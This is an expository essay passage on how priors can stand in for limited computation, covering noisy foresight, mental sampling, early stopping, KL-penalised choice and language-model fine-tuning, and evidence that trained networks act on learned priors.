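We can rewrite the conservative rule as correct updating, but the model this requires changes with the agent's belief. With γ = 1/2, an agent that thinks the two coins equally likely updates like a Bayesian who thinks they land heads 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. Once its belief in the first coin has risen to 5/6, the matching Bayesian must think they land heads 71% and 46% of the time. Together, these models form a single joint prior under which how the coin lands depends on what the agent currently expects. It would be absurd to believe this about a coin, but an agent that updated correctly from this prior, with γ shrinking over time, would predict the coin better than the Bayesian who took each hypothesis as stated.

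## How a prior is used to stand in for limited computation

It is often convenient to model a miscalculation as a belief, even though it may not be one. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all have models in which a prior stands in for calculations that an agent needs to do but can't. Five of these models cover forecasting, probability judgment, the training of neural networks, choice, and inference. In some of them, the prior is something the agent could have believed before it started calculating, while in others it only describes how far the calculation got.

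### Noisy foresight that looks like impatience

A driver sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting a pothole causes her 1 unit of discomfort on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Because this one is far away, her impression of how much discomfort it would cause has an error with a standard deviation of 3. Swerving now would cause 2 units. If the pothole is deep and would cause 4, her best estimate will on average be only 1.3, so she stays on course and hits it.

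*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows how poor foresight can look like indifference to the future. The agents in its model are perfectly patient, meaning a reward is worth the same to them whenever it comes. To value a reward, an agent imagines it and gets a signal s, which equals the true utility u plus random noise. The agent also has a normal prior over u, with mean μ and variance σᵤ², which describes how good rewards of this kind usually are.

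With normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If the noise for a reward t periods away has variance σ²(t), the weight on the signal is

D(t) = (1/σ²(t)) / (1/σ²(t) + 1/σᵤ²) = 1 / (1 + σ²(t)/σᵤ²)

and the agent's estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). The signals are right on average, so if μ is zero, the average estimate is D(t) × u. An impatient agent with perfect foresight would also multiply u by a discount factor that falls with delay. Distant events are harder to imagine, so suppose that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, σ²(t) = σₑ²t. Then

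D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt), where k = σₑ²/σᵤ²

This is *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists often find in people and animals. It can make choices reverse as time passes. With k = 0.1, for example, agents might choose between a reward of 60 and a reward of 100 that comes ten periods later. When the first reward is 20 periods away, the average estimates are 60/3 = 20 and 100/4 = 25, so most agents plan to wait. When the first reward is available immediately, the estimates are 60 and 100/2 = 50, so most agents take it.

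Economists usually attribute such reversals to poor self-control. People who know they have this problem should be willing to pay to bind themselves in advance. Gabaix and Laibson's agents wouldn't pay, because they expect their later estimates to be better than their earlier ones. Most experiments find that people will pay little for commitment, which fits noisy foresight but also fits people who lack self-control and don't realize it.

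Choices alone can't show whether people discount the future or foresee it noisily. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fits an ordinary discounting model to these agents' choices will recover D(t) as their discount function, up to a constant, though the agents don't discount at all. Noisy foresight can reproduce any discount function between 0 and 1 if we set σ²(t) = σᵤ²(1/D(t) − 1). A constant discount rate, for example, requires the variance of the noise to grow exponentially, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson consider heroic. Their explanation therefore depends on separate evidence that foresight is this noisy.

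One way to tell noise from impatience is to look at cases where the prior mean, μ, isn't zero, because noise pulls estimates towards μ while impatience pulls them towards zero. If μ is 1 and k is 0.1, noise makes an unpleasant event worth −1 seem neutral on average when it is ten periods away and attractive when it is further off, whereas impatience could only make it seem less unpleasant.

Thinking harder should also make the agents look more patient. Averaging four independent simulations divides the variance of an agent's noise by four. If k = 0.1 with one simulation, a reward ten periods away keeps 50% of its value on average, and averaging four simulations raises this to 80%. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people with higher IQ scores discount less, and that people discount more while doing another mental task. In one study, monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in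 an abstract task on a computer, but by very little in a foraging task with the same timing. The correlation with IQ is weak evidence, since intelligent people might simply be more patient. The monkey result is harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason for a monkey's patience to depend on the task.

The prior in this model is an ordinary belief about potholes or holidays, and only the noise represents the limit on computation. But the model assumes, as *A Model Disagreement* did, that the agent knows how noisy its calculations are and corrects for the noise perfectly.

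### Probability judgments from a few mental samples

People tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of nearly certain ones. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people estimate a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases. Someone estimating their chance of knocking a coconut off its stand at a fair might imagine just one throw, which succeeds. If they used the relative frequency of success as their estimate, they would conclude that success is certain.

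Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this using a prior over what the probability might be. The prior is a *Beta(β, β)* distribution, which treats success and failure symmetrically. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on evidence in the α, β rule.) At β = 1 every probability is equally likely, while smaller values favor probabilities near 0 and 1. After S successes in N samples, the best estimate is

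(S + β) / (N + 2β)

as if the person had seen β extra successes and β extra failures. With β = 1, one imagined success gives an estimate of 2/3. If the person's internal model gives the event a probability of p, then S is Np on average, and the average estimate is

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

For β = 1 and N = 8, this is 0.8p + 0.1.

Costello and Watts had already explained the same pattern as an error. In their model, people have no prior and report the relative frequency, but misread each sample with probability d. The average answer is (1 − d)p + d(1 − p), or (1 − 2d)p + d. If d = β/(N + 2β), this is the same line as before. For β = 1 and N = 8, d is 0.1, so someone who uses the prior gives the same answers on average as someone who has no prior but misreads one sample in ten.

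Their individual answers vary by different amounts. The variance is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)² for the person with the prior and m(1 − m)/N for the person who misreads samples, where m is the average answer. With eight samples each, we get:

| Probability in the person's internal model | Average answer of both | Standard deviation with the prior | Standard deviation with misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
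| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The first row distinguishes the models best. If someone's internal model rules an event out, none of their samples contain it. A person with the prior answers 0.1 every time, while a person who misreads samples sometimes says 0 and sometimes 1/8 or more. Changing the number of samples in the misreading model can't remove this difference.

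Data from people favor the model with the prior in some analyses but not others. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about the chances of weather such as "icy" and "frosty" on a random day in England. The questions included conditional probabilities, for which the two models predict different averages. The model with the prior best fitted the average answers of 40 people, and the misreading model best fitted those of 18. In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related kinds of weather, the counts were 52 and 32. But when the researchers fitted the full spread of answers instead of the averages, the model with the prior did better only if they capped the number of samples at a small value, such as 17. With larger caps, the models did equally well in the first experiment, and the misreading model fitted more people in the second. Zhu and colleagues point out that people round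 their answers, which distorts the spread.

Giving people more time could also tell the two apart, if they use it to draw more samples. When N doubles from 8 to 16, the average answer of the person with the prior changes from 0.8p + 0.1 to 0.89p + 0.06. The average answer of the person who misreads one sample in ten stays at 0.8p + 0.1, though their answers vary less.

The prior also has some independent support. Zhu and colleagues used data from an earlier study that counted how often phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" occur in a large collection of British English and asked people what probability each phrase conveys. A Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution fitted these data best. With that prior, a d of 0.1 corresponds to only about two samples.

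This prior is still strange because the same Beta distribution applies to every question, which makes the answers inconsistent. Suppose we ask about twenty outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. With β = 1 and N = 8, each answer is at least 0.1, so the twenty answers add up to at least 2. A trader could sell this person a $1 ticket on each outcome for at least $2 in total and pay out only $1. A joint prior over the outcomes could not lead to this sure loss, because its probabilities would add up to 1.

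The person's internal model already implies a value of p, but the person can't access it directly. The Beta prior therefore represents uncertainty about the result of a calculation, like an agent's uncertainty about 17 × 23. Zhu and colleagues argue that coherence has little value for someone who draws new samples for every question, since their answers will contradict each other anyway, and that accuracy matters more.

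The number of samples may also vary with the question. People sometimes judge "A and B" more likely than A alone. To explain this, Zhu and colleagues propose that people may draw fewer samples for conjunctions, which take longer to check. Suppose A has a probability of 0.2 and "A and B" has 0.15. With the same prior for both, the average estimate is 0.26 from eight samples for A and 0.325 from two samples for the conjunction. *The samplr package*, a software collection of such models, also covers choices, response times and confidence, which may make it easier to tell the models apart.

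### Training that stops early

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors on its training examples. People often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, either to save computation or to avoid fitting noise in the examples. The weights then stay closer to their starting values, as they would under a prior that favored those values.

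In the simplest case we can calculate this prior exactly. Take one weight w that starts at zero, and let w* be the value that fits the training data best. Suppose the loss is ½λ(w − w*)², where the *curvature* λ measures how sharply the loss rises as w moves away from w*. A step of size η changes w by −ηλ(w − w*), so it multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − ηλ. After t steps,

w = (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ) × w*

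Now consider a Bayesian who treats the loss as a negative log likelihood, has a normal prior for w with mean zero and precision κ, and picks the most probable value of w. This means minimizing ½λ(w − w*)² + ½κw², which gives w = λ/(λ + κ) × w*. The two answers agree if

κ = λ(1 − ηλ)ᵗ / (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)

Here are some values for η = 0.1:

| Steps | Prior precision when λ = 1 | Prior precision when λ = 4 |
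|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.00015 |

The equivalent prior gets weaker as training goes on, so it depends on the computation budget. It also depends on the data, whereas a real prior wouldn't change when more data arrived. If the loss is summed over the examples, four times as many similar examples raise λ from 1 to 4, and the equivalent precision after ten steps falls from 0.54 to 0.024. With the larger dataset, a Bayesian who kept a precision of 0.54 would move the weight 88% of the way to w*, but gradient descent moves it 99.4% of the way. The equivalent prior still depends on the data if the loss is averaged instead. Averaging keeps λ at 1 but divides the log likelihood by the number of examples, so four times as much data would make the equivalent prior four times as precise.

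In a linear model, the curvature depends on the inputs but not on the answers the model learns to predict. We can therefore write down the prior once we know which patients' records the model will train on, before we know their diagnoses. It is a legitimate prior for that set of patients, though we need a different one for any other set.

In a model with many weights, the curvature differs by direction, so the prior precision does too. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) proves that in linear regression the equivalence holds for almost any sequence of step sizes. To get the more usual prior, which has the same precision in every direction, it needs a separate step size for each direction. It also cites a result that, when training uses infinitesimally small steps, the expected error on new data is at most about 1.69 times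 that of a suitable equal-precision prior. So an equal-precision prior may be a fair guide to how well the trained model performs, even if it is wrong about the individual weights.

With large steps there may be no equivalent prior. If η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the first step overshoots, taking the weight to 1.5 times w*. The formula then gives κ = −5, and no normal distribution has a negative precision. A Bayesian's estimate would lie between the prior mean and the best fit. After a second step the weight is 0.75 times w*, and κ is 5. Although a negative penalty can't represent a belief, Sonthalia and colleagues note that it isn't always bad, since earlier work found that the penalty giving the best predictions can be negative.

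In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) used the equivalence to interpret a method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn each new task in a few gradient steps. The starting weights act as the mean of a prior, and stopping after a few steps keeps the network near them. The mean is the best candidate here for something learned and stable, because it comes from earlier tasks and doesn't depend on how long the network trains on the next one.

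The equivalence is exact only for linear models with squared error. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) extends the argument to very wide two-layer networks by treating the model as linear in the changes to its output weights. For nonlinear models in general, Grant and colleagues claim only that the stopping point is a peak of some implicit posterior, not necessarily the highest. The curvature can change as the weights move, so we may have to run the training to work out the corresponding prior.

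### Costly departures from a default

Limited agents often fall back on habit. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model an agent that starts from a default policy π₀, which gives a probability for each action a, and pays a cost for departing from it. The agent chooses a new policy p to maximize

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π₀(a))

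where U(a) is the utility of the action and β now measures the agent's resources. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of p from π₀. It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The logarithm comes from an assumption that narrowing down the options in two stages costs as much as doing so in one.

The best policy is

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the utility, which gives U(a) = (1/β)(log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + log Z). If we substitute this into the agent's objective, π₀ cancels and we are left with

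(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a))

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from π, which is never negative and is zero only if p = π. So the agent can't do better than π.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(βU) as the likelihood. Suppose a doctor habitually treats one patient in ten, and for a particular patient treatment is worth one unit more than going home. The odds that she treats this patient are 1/9 × exp(β). With β = 0, she has no time to think and treats with probability 0.1. With β = 1.39, the odds quadruple, as a correct reasoner's would after a positive test, and the probability rises to 0.31. With β = 5, the probability is 0.94.

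But the 0.1 describes her habits, not how common the condition is. Her beliefs about the patient are already part of U, because the utility of treating someone depends on how likely they are to be ill. Two doctors with the same beliefs may have different defaults because they trained in different hospitals. If we read π₀ as a prior over the world, we would wrongly conclude that their beliefs differ.

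Ortega and Braun also apply the formula to beliefs, where p₀ gives the probabilities of events and U gives the gains they would bring. A positive β then describes an optimist, who exaggerates the chance of good outcomes, and a negative β describes a pessimist. Here p₀ does describe the world, but the exponential factor now represents the agent's attitude to risk or its distrust of its model, not its effort.

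An agent that had to solve this optimization problem would do more work than one that just looked for the best action. Ortega and Braun avoid this difficulty by describing an agent that tries options at random, keeps the best one, and stops when its resources run out. An outside observer can use the formula to describe the agent's choices, though the agent itself doesn't reason about its limits. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) likewise interprets the trade-off as one model of bounded rationality, which explains why an agent with limited processing may miss the best option.

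The formula and the random search agree only roughly. Ortega and Braun prove an upper bound on the difference between the two that shrinks as the number of samples grows, but with many samples both put almost all their probability on the best option anyway. If the doctor samples ten actions from her default and keeps the best, she treats with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, which corresponds to β = 2.8. With twenty samples, the probability is 0.88 and β is 4.2, so doubling her effort increases β but doesn't double it.

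### Language models trained with a KL penalty

Developers use the same objective to adjust language models. They first train a model to predict text, then use *reinforcement learning* to make it produce text that gets a high score from a reward function r. If they train it only to maximize the score, its output collapses onto the best-scoring text. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty, c times the KL divergence from the original model. If we replace U with r and 1/β with c, this is Ortega and Braun's problem, so the optimal model gives each text x a probability proportional to

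π₀(x) exp(r(x)/c)

as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also derives.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence. If the original model gives two possible replies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the less likely one earns one more unit of reward, its probability rises to 0.23 when c = 1 and to 0.94 when c = 0.2. A smaller penalty therefore makes the same reward stronger evidence. Korbak and Perez value this view partly because it separates choosing the distribution we want from training a model to approximate it.

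However, the reward is not evidence in the usual sense, because nothing has been observed that was more likely under one reply than the other. If we take the trained model as the new default and train it again with the same reward and penalty, the optimum multiplies each reply's relative probability by exp(r/c) a second time, just as halving c would have done. Updating twice on the same test report would be a mistake, but developers can reasonably train twice if they want a stronger effect. Like the doctor's default, π₀ is a distribution over what the model produces. This leaves open whether it also contains beliefs about the world that the text describes.

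Stopping training early can have much the same effect as a penalty, even if the developers set c to zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports earlier experiments that compared models trained with and without an explicit penalty at the same KL divergence. The penalty raised the score on the reward function used for training, but not the true reward that this function was meant to approximate.

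### Approximate inference and the α, β rule

Applying Bayes' rule exactly means adding up probabilities over every possible state, which often takes too long. *Variational inference* turns the calculation into a search for the distribution q that makes

Σ q(s) log(q(s)/p(s)) − Σ q(s) log f(s)

as small as possible, where p is the prior and f(s) is the likelihood of the evidence in state s. The first sum keeps q close to the prior, and the second rewards it for fitting the evidence. If we may choose any q, the answer is the exact posterior.

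Strzalecki gets the α, β rule by changing what the agent minimizes. Give the evidence a weight v instead of 1, and add h times the entropy of q, −Σ q(s) log q(s), which measures how spread out q is. The objective becomes

(1 − h) Σ q(s) log q(s) − Σ q(s) log(p(s) f(s)ᵛ)

If h is below 1, we can divide by 1 − h without changing which q is best. The result is, apart from a constant, the KL divergence of q from a distribution proportional to

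p(s)^(1/(1 − h)) × f(s)^(v/(1 − h))

so this distribution is the best q. It follows the α, β rule with α = 1/(1 − h) and β = v/(1 − h). An agent with α = 1 and β = 1/2, for example, has v = 1/2 and h = 0. If h is 1 or more, the agent dislikes uncertainty so much that it puts all its probability on whichever state makes p(s)f(s)ᵛ largest.

This derivation doesn't save any computation. Strzalecki points out that even the original variational problem is as hard as Bayes' rule if we solve it exactly, since the answer is the same. In practice, computation is saved by allowing only simple distributions or adding terms that make the problem easier, but he leaves this out. He derives an agent that wants something other than the Bayesian posterior, and he doesn't show that a shortage of time would make an agent want this.

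A real restriction can produce quite different errors. Suppose a patient has each of two illnesses with probability 0.1, independently, and a test shows that she has exactly one of them. By symmetry, the correct probability of each is now 1/2. But suppose the agent can only use distributions in which the illnesses are independent. If it gave each illness probability 1/2, it would also give probability 1/4 to her having both, which the test has ruled out, so the divergence would be infinite. The divergence is finite only if the agent gives probability 1 to one illness and 0 to the other. It is the same whichever illness the agent picks, so the agent becomes certain of one, and which one depends on where its search started.

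No values of α and β reproduce this, because the prior and the likelihood are the same for both illnesses, and so is any posterior the rule computes from them. A misspecified model in which the test detects only the first illness could reproduce it, but if the agent had started its search elsewhere, we would have to give it the opposite belief about the same test.

### Which of these priors stay fixed

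For each model, we can ask whether its prior exists before the data arrive and whether the prior stays the same when the agent gets more time or computing power.

| Model | What the prior describes | Fixed before the data? | What a larger budget changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy foresight | How good events of a certain kind are | Yes | The noise in the simulations |
| Mental sampling | What probabilities are usually like | Yes | The number of samples |
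| Early stopping | The weights | No, it depends on the inputs | The prior's precision |
| Costly departures from a default | Actions or texts | Yes | The resource parameter β |
| Reweighted inference | Hypotheses | Yes | Nothing that the model specifies |

If the prior does not depend on the budget, the model makes testable predictions. Suppose we learn a doctor's default by asking her for instant decisions, and then find that with a minute to think, a utility difference of 1 multiplies her odds of choosing the better option by 4. Ortega and Braun's formula implies that a difference of 2 should multiply them by 16 in the same minute. With ten minutes, β may be higher, but π₀ must stay the same. If we also have to change π₀ to fit her choices, it is no longer a default, and we are only redescribing those choices.

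When a language model is trained with a KL penalty, developers choose the penalty c, and it doesn't measure computing power. More training brings the model closer to the optimum for a given c. If training stops well short of that optimum, the formula describes a target the model hasn't reached, and an estimate of c from the model's behavior will depend partly on the number of training steps.

Early stopping is the clearest failure. Someone who examined the one-weight learner after ten steps, with λ = 1, would infer a prior precision of 0.54. If they treated this as a belief, they would expect ten more steps on the same data to change nothing, since a Bayesian who has finished updating on some data doesn't update on it again. But those steps move the weight from 65% to 88% of the best-fitting value. Predicting that change requires the step size, the number of steps and the curvature, which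 are enough to calculate the weight without a prior.

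## The case that trained networks act on a learned prior

Training data provide a more stable candidate for a network's prior than early stopping does. If the data come from a mixture of tasks, a well-trained network should predict like a Bayesian whose prior is that mixture. This is the main argument for treating a network's mistakes as beliefs, and researchers have tested it on problems where they could calculate the Bayesian answer.

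### Log loss and the Bayesian prediction

Suppose we train a network on patients' records, each a sequence of results from the 80%-accurate test. One patient in ten has the condition, but the records don't show which patients have it. At each point in a record, the network outputs a probability that the next result will be positive. Training reduces the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next result.

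Take all the records that begin with a positive result. Of these patients, 4/13 have the condition, so the next result is positive in 4/13 × 0.8 + 9/13 × 0.2 = 5/13 of cases. If the network outputs p for these records, its average loss on the next result is

−(5/13) log p − (8/13) log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 5/13. A Bayesian who knew the base rate and the test's accuracy would give the same probability. The network can get there just by matching frequencies.

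Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the general argument. Let p(τ) be the share of training sequences that come from task τ. The probability of a sequence x under the whole mixture is then

ξ(x) = Σ p(τ) P(x | τ)

If a network gives the sequence probability π(x), its expected log loss exceeds that of ξ by

Σ ξ(x) log(ξ(x)/π(x))

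This is the KL divergence of ξ from π, so no predictor has a lower expected loss than ξ, and only ξ itself reaches the minimum. We can also write ξ as a rule for predicting the next item:

ξ(next | earlier) = Σ P(τ | earlier) × P(next | earlier, τ)

The first factor in the sum is each task's posterior probability under the prior p(τ). A network that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior is the training mixture, even if no part of the network computes a posterior. If training minimizes squared error instead, the optimal network outputs the mean of that Bayesian's predictive distribution.

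Now suppose we train a second network in a clinic where half of the patients have the condition. If both networks reach the lowest possible loss, they give these probabilities that the next result will be positive:

| Results so far | Trained where 10% have the condition | Trained where 50% have it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| One negative | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| One positive | 0.38 | 0.68 |
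| Five positives | 0.795 | 0.799 |

If we use the second network on the general population, it makes the same mistake after a positive result as a doctor who ignores the base rate. But the network's mistake does come from a prior of 0.5. Its prediction before any test also fits that prior, and we can trace the prior to the clinic's records.

### What the argument assumes

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for this result. Some setting of the weights must produce the Bayesian predictions, and training must find it. Training can fail to find it because the loss counts each situation in proportion to how often it occurs. For example, only about one record in 9,500 begins with five positives followed by five negatives. The correct prediction there is 0.26, since the positives and negatives cancel out. A network that outputs 0.4 instead adds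 less than 0.00001 to its average loss, so training does little to correct the error.

The argument also assumes that the network's inputs resemble those in training. If ξ gives a sequence probability zero, the network's predictions on it don't affect the loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't determine them.

Longer inputs are a simple test of this assumption. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports on small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences of 20 items. Their uncertainty matched the exact Bayesian value almost perfectly up to that length, but the error grew steadily on sequences of 30 and 50. *Universal priors* (2026) also found a transformer very close to the exact Bayesian estimator for its training prior. On longer inputs, its answers fitted a rule that raises the likelihood to some power before updating, which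 is the α, β rule with α = 1. A network can thus act on its training prior for familiar inputs but weight the evidence differently for unfamiliar ones.

### Every next-token predictor has a joint prior

A *token* is a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word. If a network gives a probability for each token given the earlier ones, we can multiply these to get the probability of a whole sequence:

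P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

and so on for longer sequences. This is the chain rule. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses it to extend a transformer's next-token probabilities to a single distribution over infinite sequences.

Every such network therefore has a joint prior over sequences, even before training, and its predictions follow from that prior by Bayes' rule. This is true even if its predictions are absurd, which is the "embarrassment of Bayesian riches" discussed earlier.

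A prior over something hidden, such as a coin's bias, is harder to come by. A sequence is *exchangeable* if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence is exchangeable, we can write its probability as

P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = ∫ P(x₁ | θ) × ... × P(xₙ | θ) dΠ(θ)

where θ is a hidden parameter and Π is a unique prior over it. Given θ, the items are independent. In this case, as *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) points out, next-item probabilities are enough to define a Bayesian model.

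The converse holds because the product on the right is the same in any order. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, 0.7 after a head and 0.4 after a tail. Heads followed by tails has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, but tails followed by heads has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so no prior over a fixed bias can produce these probabilities. If the network gave heads a probability of 0.3 after a tail, both sequences would have probability 0.15.

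The theorem applies only to infinite sequences. If we draw two cards, one red and one black, without replacement, both orders are equally likely, but no hidden bias explains why the colors always differ. Ordinary text isn't even exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different probabilities. We can therefore hope to find a prior of this kind in a language model only on inputs such as lists of coin tosses or solved examples.

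### Networks that match a known Bayesian

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) gave a theoretical version of the log-loss argument for agents with memory. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested it on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the networks carried information from one step to the next in an internal state.

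After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents. Mikulik and colleagues also compared their internal states by training a separate network to translate each agent's states into the other's, then checking whether the translated states led to the right outputs. The translation worked well from the trained networks to the Bayesian agents, but less reliably in reverse. The researchers suspect that the trained networks store more information than they need. A Bayesian agent ends up in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a trained network may end up in two different states that lead to the same prediction.

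Engineers can also choose the prior. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes "prior-data fitted networks", which train on data sampled from a prior the designer specifies and then approximate Bayesian predictions for that prior.

If a network acts on a prior, a prompt should work like evidence. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins whose biases were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then looked for short prefixes that would adapt the networks to new tasks. In theory, a suitable prefix can prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, because evidence can concentrate a prior on one value. But no prefix should prepare it for a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, because that task needs a distribution with two peaks, and updating a uniform prior on any record of tosses leaves only one.

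The experimental results were consistent with this, even for prefixes made of arbitrary numerical vectors instead of tokens. Changing the weights could overcome the limit. However, some vector prefixes also made untrained networks predict well. These networks had no learned prior to update, so prompts can influence a network in ways the Bayesian account does not explain.

### A network with a different prior from its training mixture

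*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports networks that act on a different prior from the one expected from the log-loss argument. The researchers trained transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each task was a list of eight coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy input-output pairs produced with those coefficients. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained the networks only on those.

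Two Bayesians might predict the outputs. One has the training mixture as its prior, so it considers only the tasks in the training set. The other has a normal prior over all possible coefficients, which leads to ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Suppose each task is a single slope, and the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1. If the examples in the prompt come from a line with slope 0.5, the Bayesian with the training prior ends up nearly certain that the slope is 1, while the one with the normal prior ends up close to 0.5.

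With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the Bayesian with the training prior, and so did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to depart from that Bayesian. Training on more examples per task moved the transformer towards the training prior when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but towards ridge regression when it was above the threshold, even though this made its training loss higher than it could have been.

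Too little training on each task doesn't obviously explain this, since the standard training run with 32,768 tasks included about 3,900 sequences from each. The network also hadn't simply blurred the tasks together. Raventós and colleagues tested a Bayesian predictor whose prior replaced each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks. Even with the best cloud size, it did worse on new tasks than the transformer.

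This is the clearest case in which a network's "error" is equivalent to using a different prior. The network makes mistakes by the standard of its training objective, because it spreads its predictions over tasks that never occur in training. But a single normal distribution accounts closely for these mistakes, and also for the network's answers on new tasks. We don't need to adjust this prior for each prompt, and we have an independent reason to consider it, because the training tasks were drawn from it. The paper's title calls the behavior "non-Bayesian", but it is non-Bayesian only relative to the training mixture.

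The result does weaken the log-loss argument. Genewein and colleagues expect networks to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. Here, more training moved a network further from the Bayesian ideal in that argument and towards a Bayesian that generalizes better. So to predict a network's prior, we need to know something about how it learns as well as what data it sees. For instance, Raventós and colleagues found that penalizing large weights lowered the threshold, while making a small network larger raised it.

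### Mixing two priors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which prior a network will act on. They trained transformers on three problems: regression, classifying items, and predicting draws from urns of colored balls. For each one, they compared the network with a "memorizing" Bayesian, whose prior covers only the training tasks, and a "generalizing" Bayesian, whose prior is the distribution that the tasks came from. They modeled the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two, with

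log odds of memorizing = c × N^(1 − a) × (memorizer's advantage in loss) − (memorizer's extra complexity)

where N is the amount of training. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorizer has to store every task, so it is more complex, and the generalizer dominates early on. With more training, the memorizer's lower loss matters more.

The formula has three adjustable numbers: c, a, and an exponent for complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to part of the data from 11 training runs, then used the formula to predict the networks' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fitting. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance on average. Its agreement score in classification was 0.92, and its predictions for the urns had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' outputs.

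They also found that, in the urn problem, networks with very many training tasks still drifted slowly towards memorizing, contrary to Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that such networks only move away from it. The time until memorizing takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, so training could easily end before it happens. If the same is true for regression, the normal prior there describes only a stage of training, and it depends on the training budget much as the early-stopping prior does.

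Wurgaft and colleagues call their model hierarchical Bayesian, but in it the evidence from training grows with N^(1 − a) rather than N, the amount of training. A Bayesian who counted every independent training sequence in full would have a = 0. The a in the exponent represents how slowly networks learn, and the complexity penalty shrinks as networks get wider, so both represent limits on computation.

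The averaging isn't fully Bayesian either, because its weights don't change as the network reads a prompt. Suppose the training coins land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and each of the two Bayesians gets a weight of one half. After 20 heads in a row, the memorizer gives the next head a probability of 0.80 and a generalizer with a uniform prior gives 0.95, so the fixed average is 0.88. A Bayesian who started with a half-and-half mixture of the two priors would give 0.94, having shifted weight toward the generalizer because the training coins explain these tosses badly. This model covers only familiar tasks, where the difference may be small, but it could matter for new ones.

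### Coin tosses and language models

In these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks. For language models, we don't know the training mixture, so we have to infer the prior from behavior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues did this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), using open models from 2024 and earlier, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 and Mistral 7B. They gave each model 50 versions of a prompt like "I flipped a coin and it landed on", compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and found that every model favored heads.

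Gupta and colleagues call this preference for "heads" a biased prior. They note that some models' vocabularies have a single token for "heads" but split "tails" in two, because the word was too rare in the data. The preference can accurately reflect that people write "heads" more often, even if coins land on both sides equally.

Telling the models the coin's bias had little effect. When the prompt said, for example, "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing them example tosses worked better. As few as three brought predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though 100 still left a gap. The paper concludes that the models mostly update correctly and that their errors come from bad priors.

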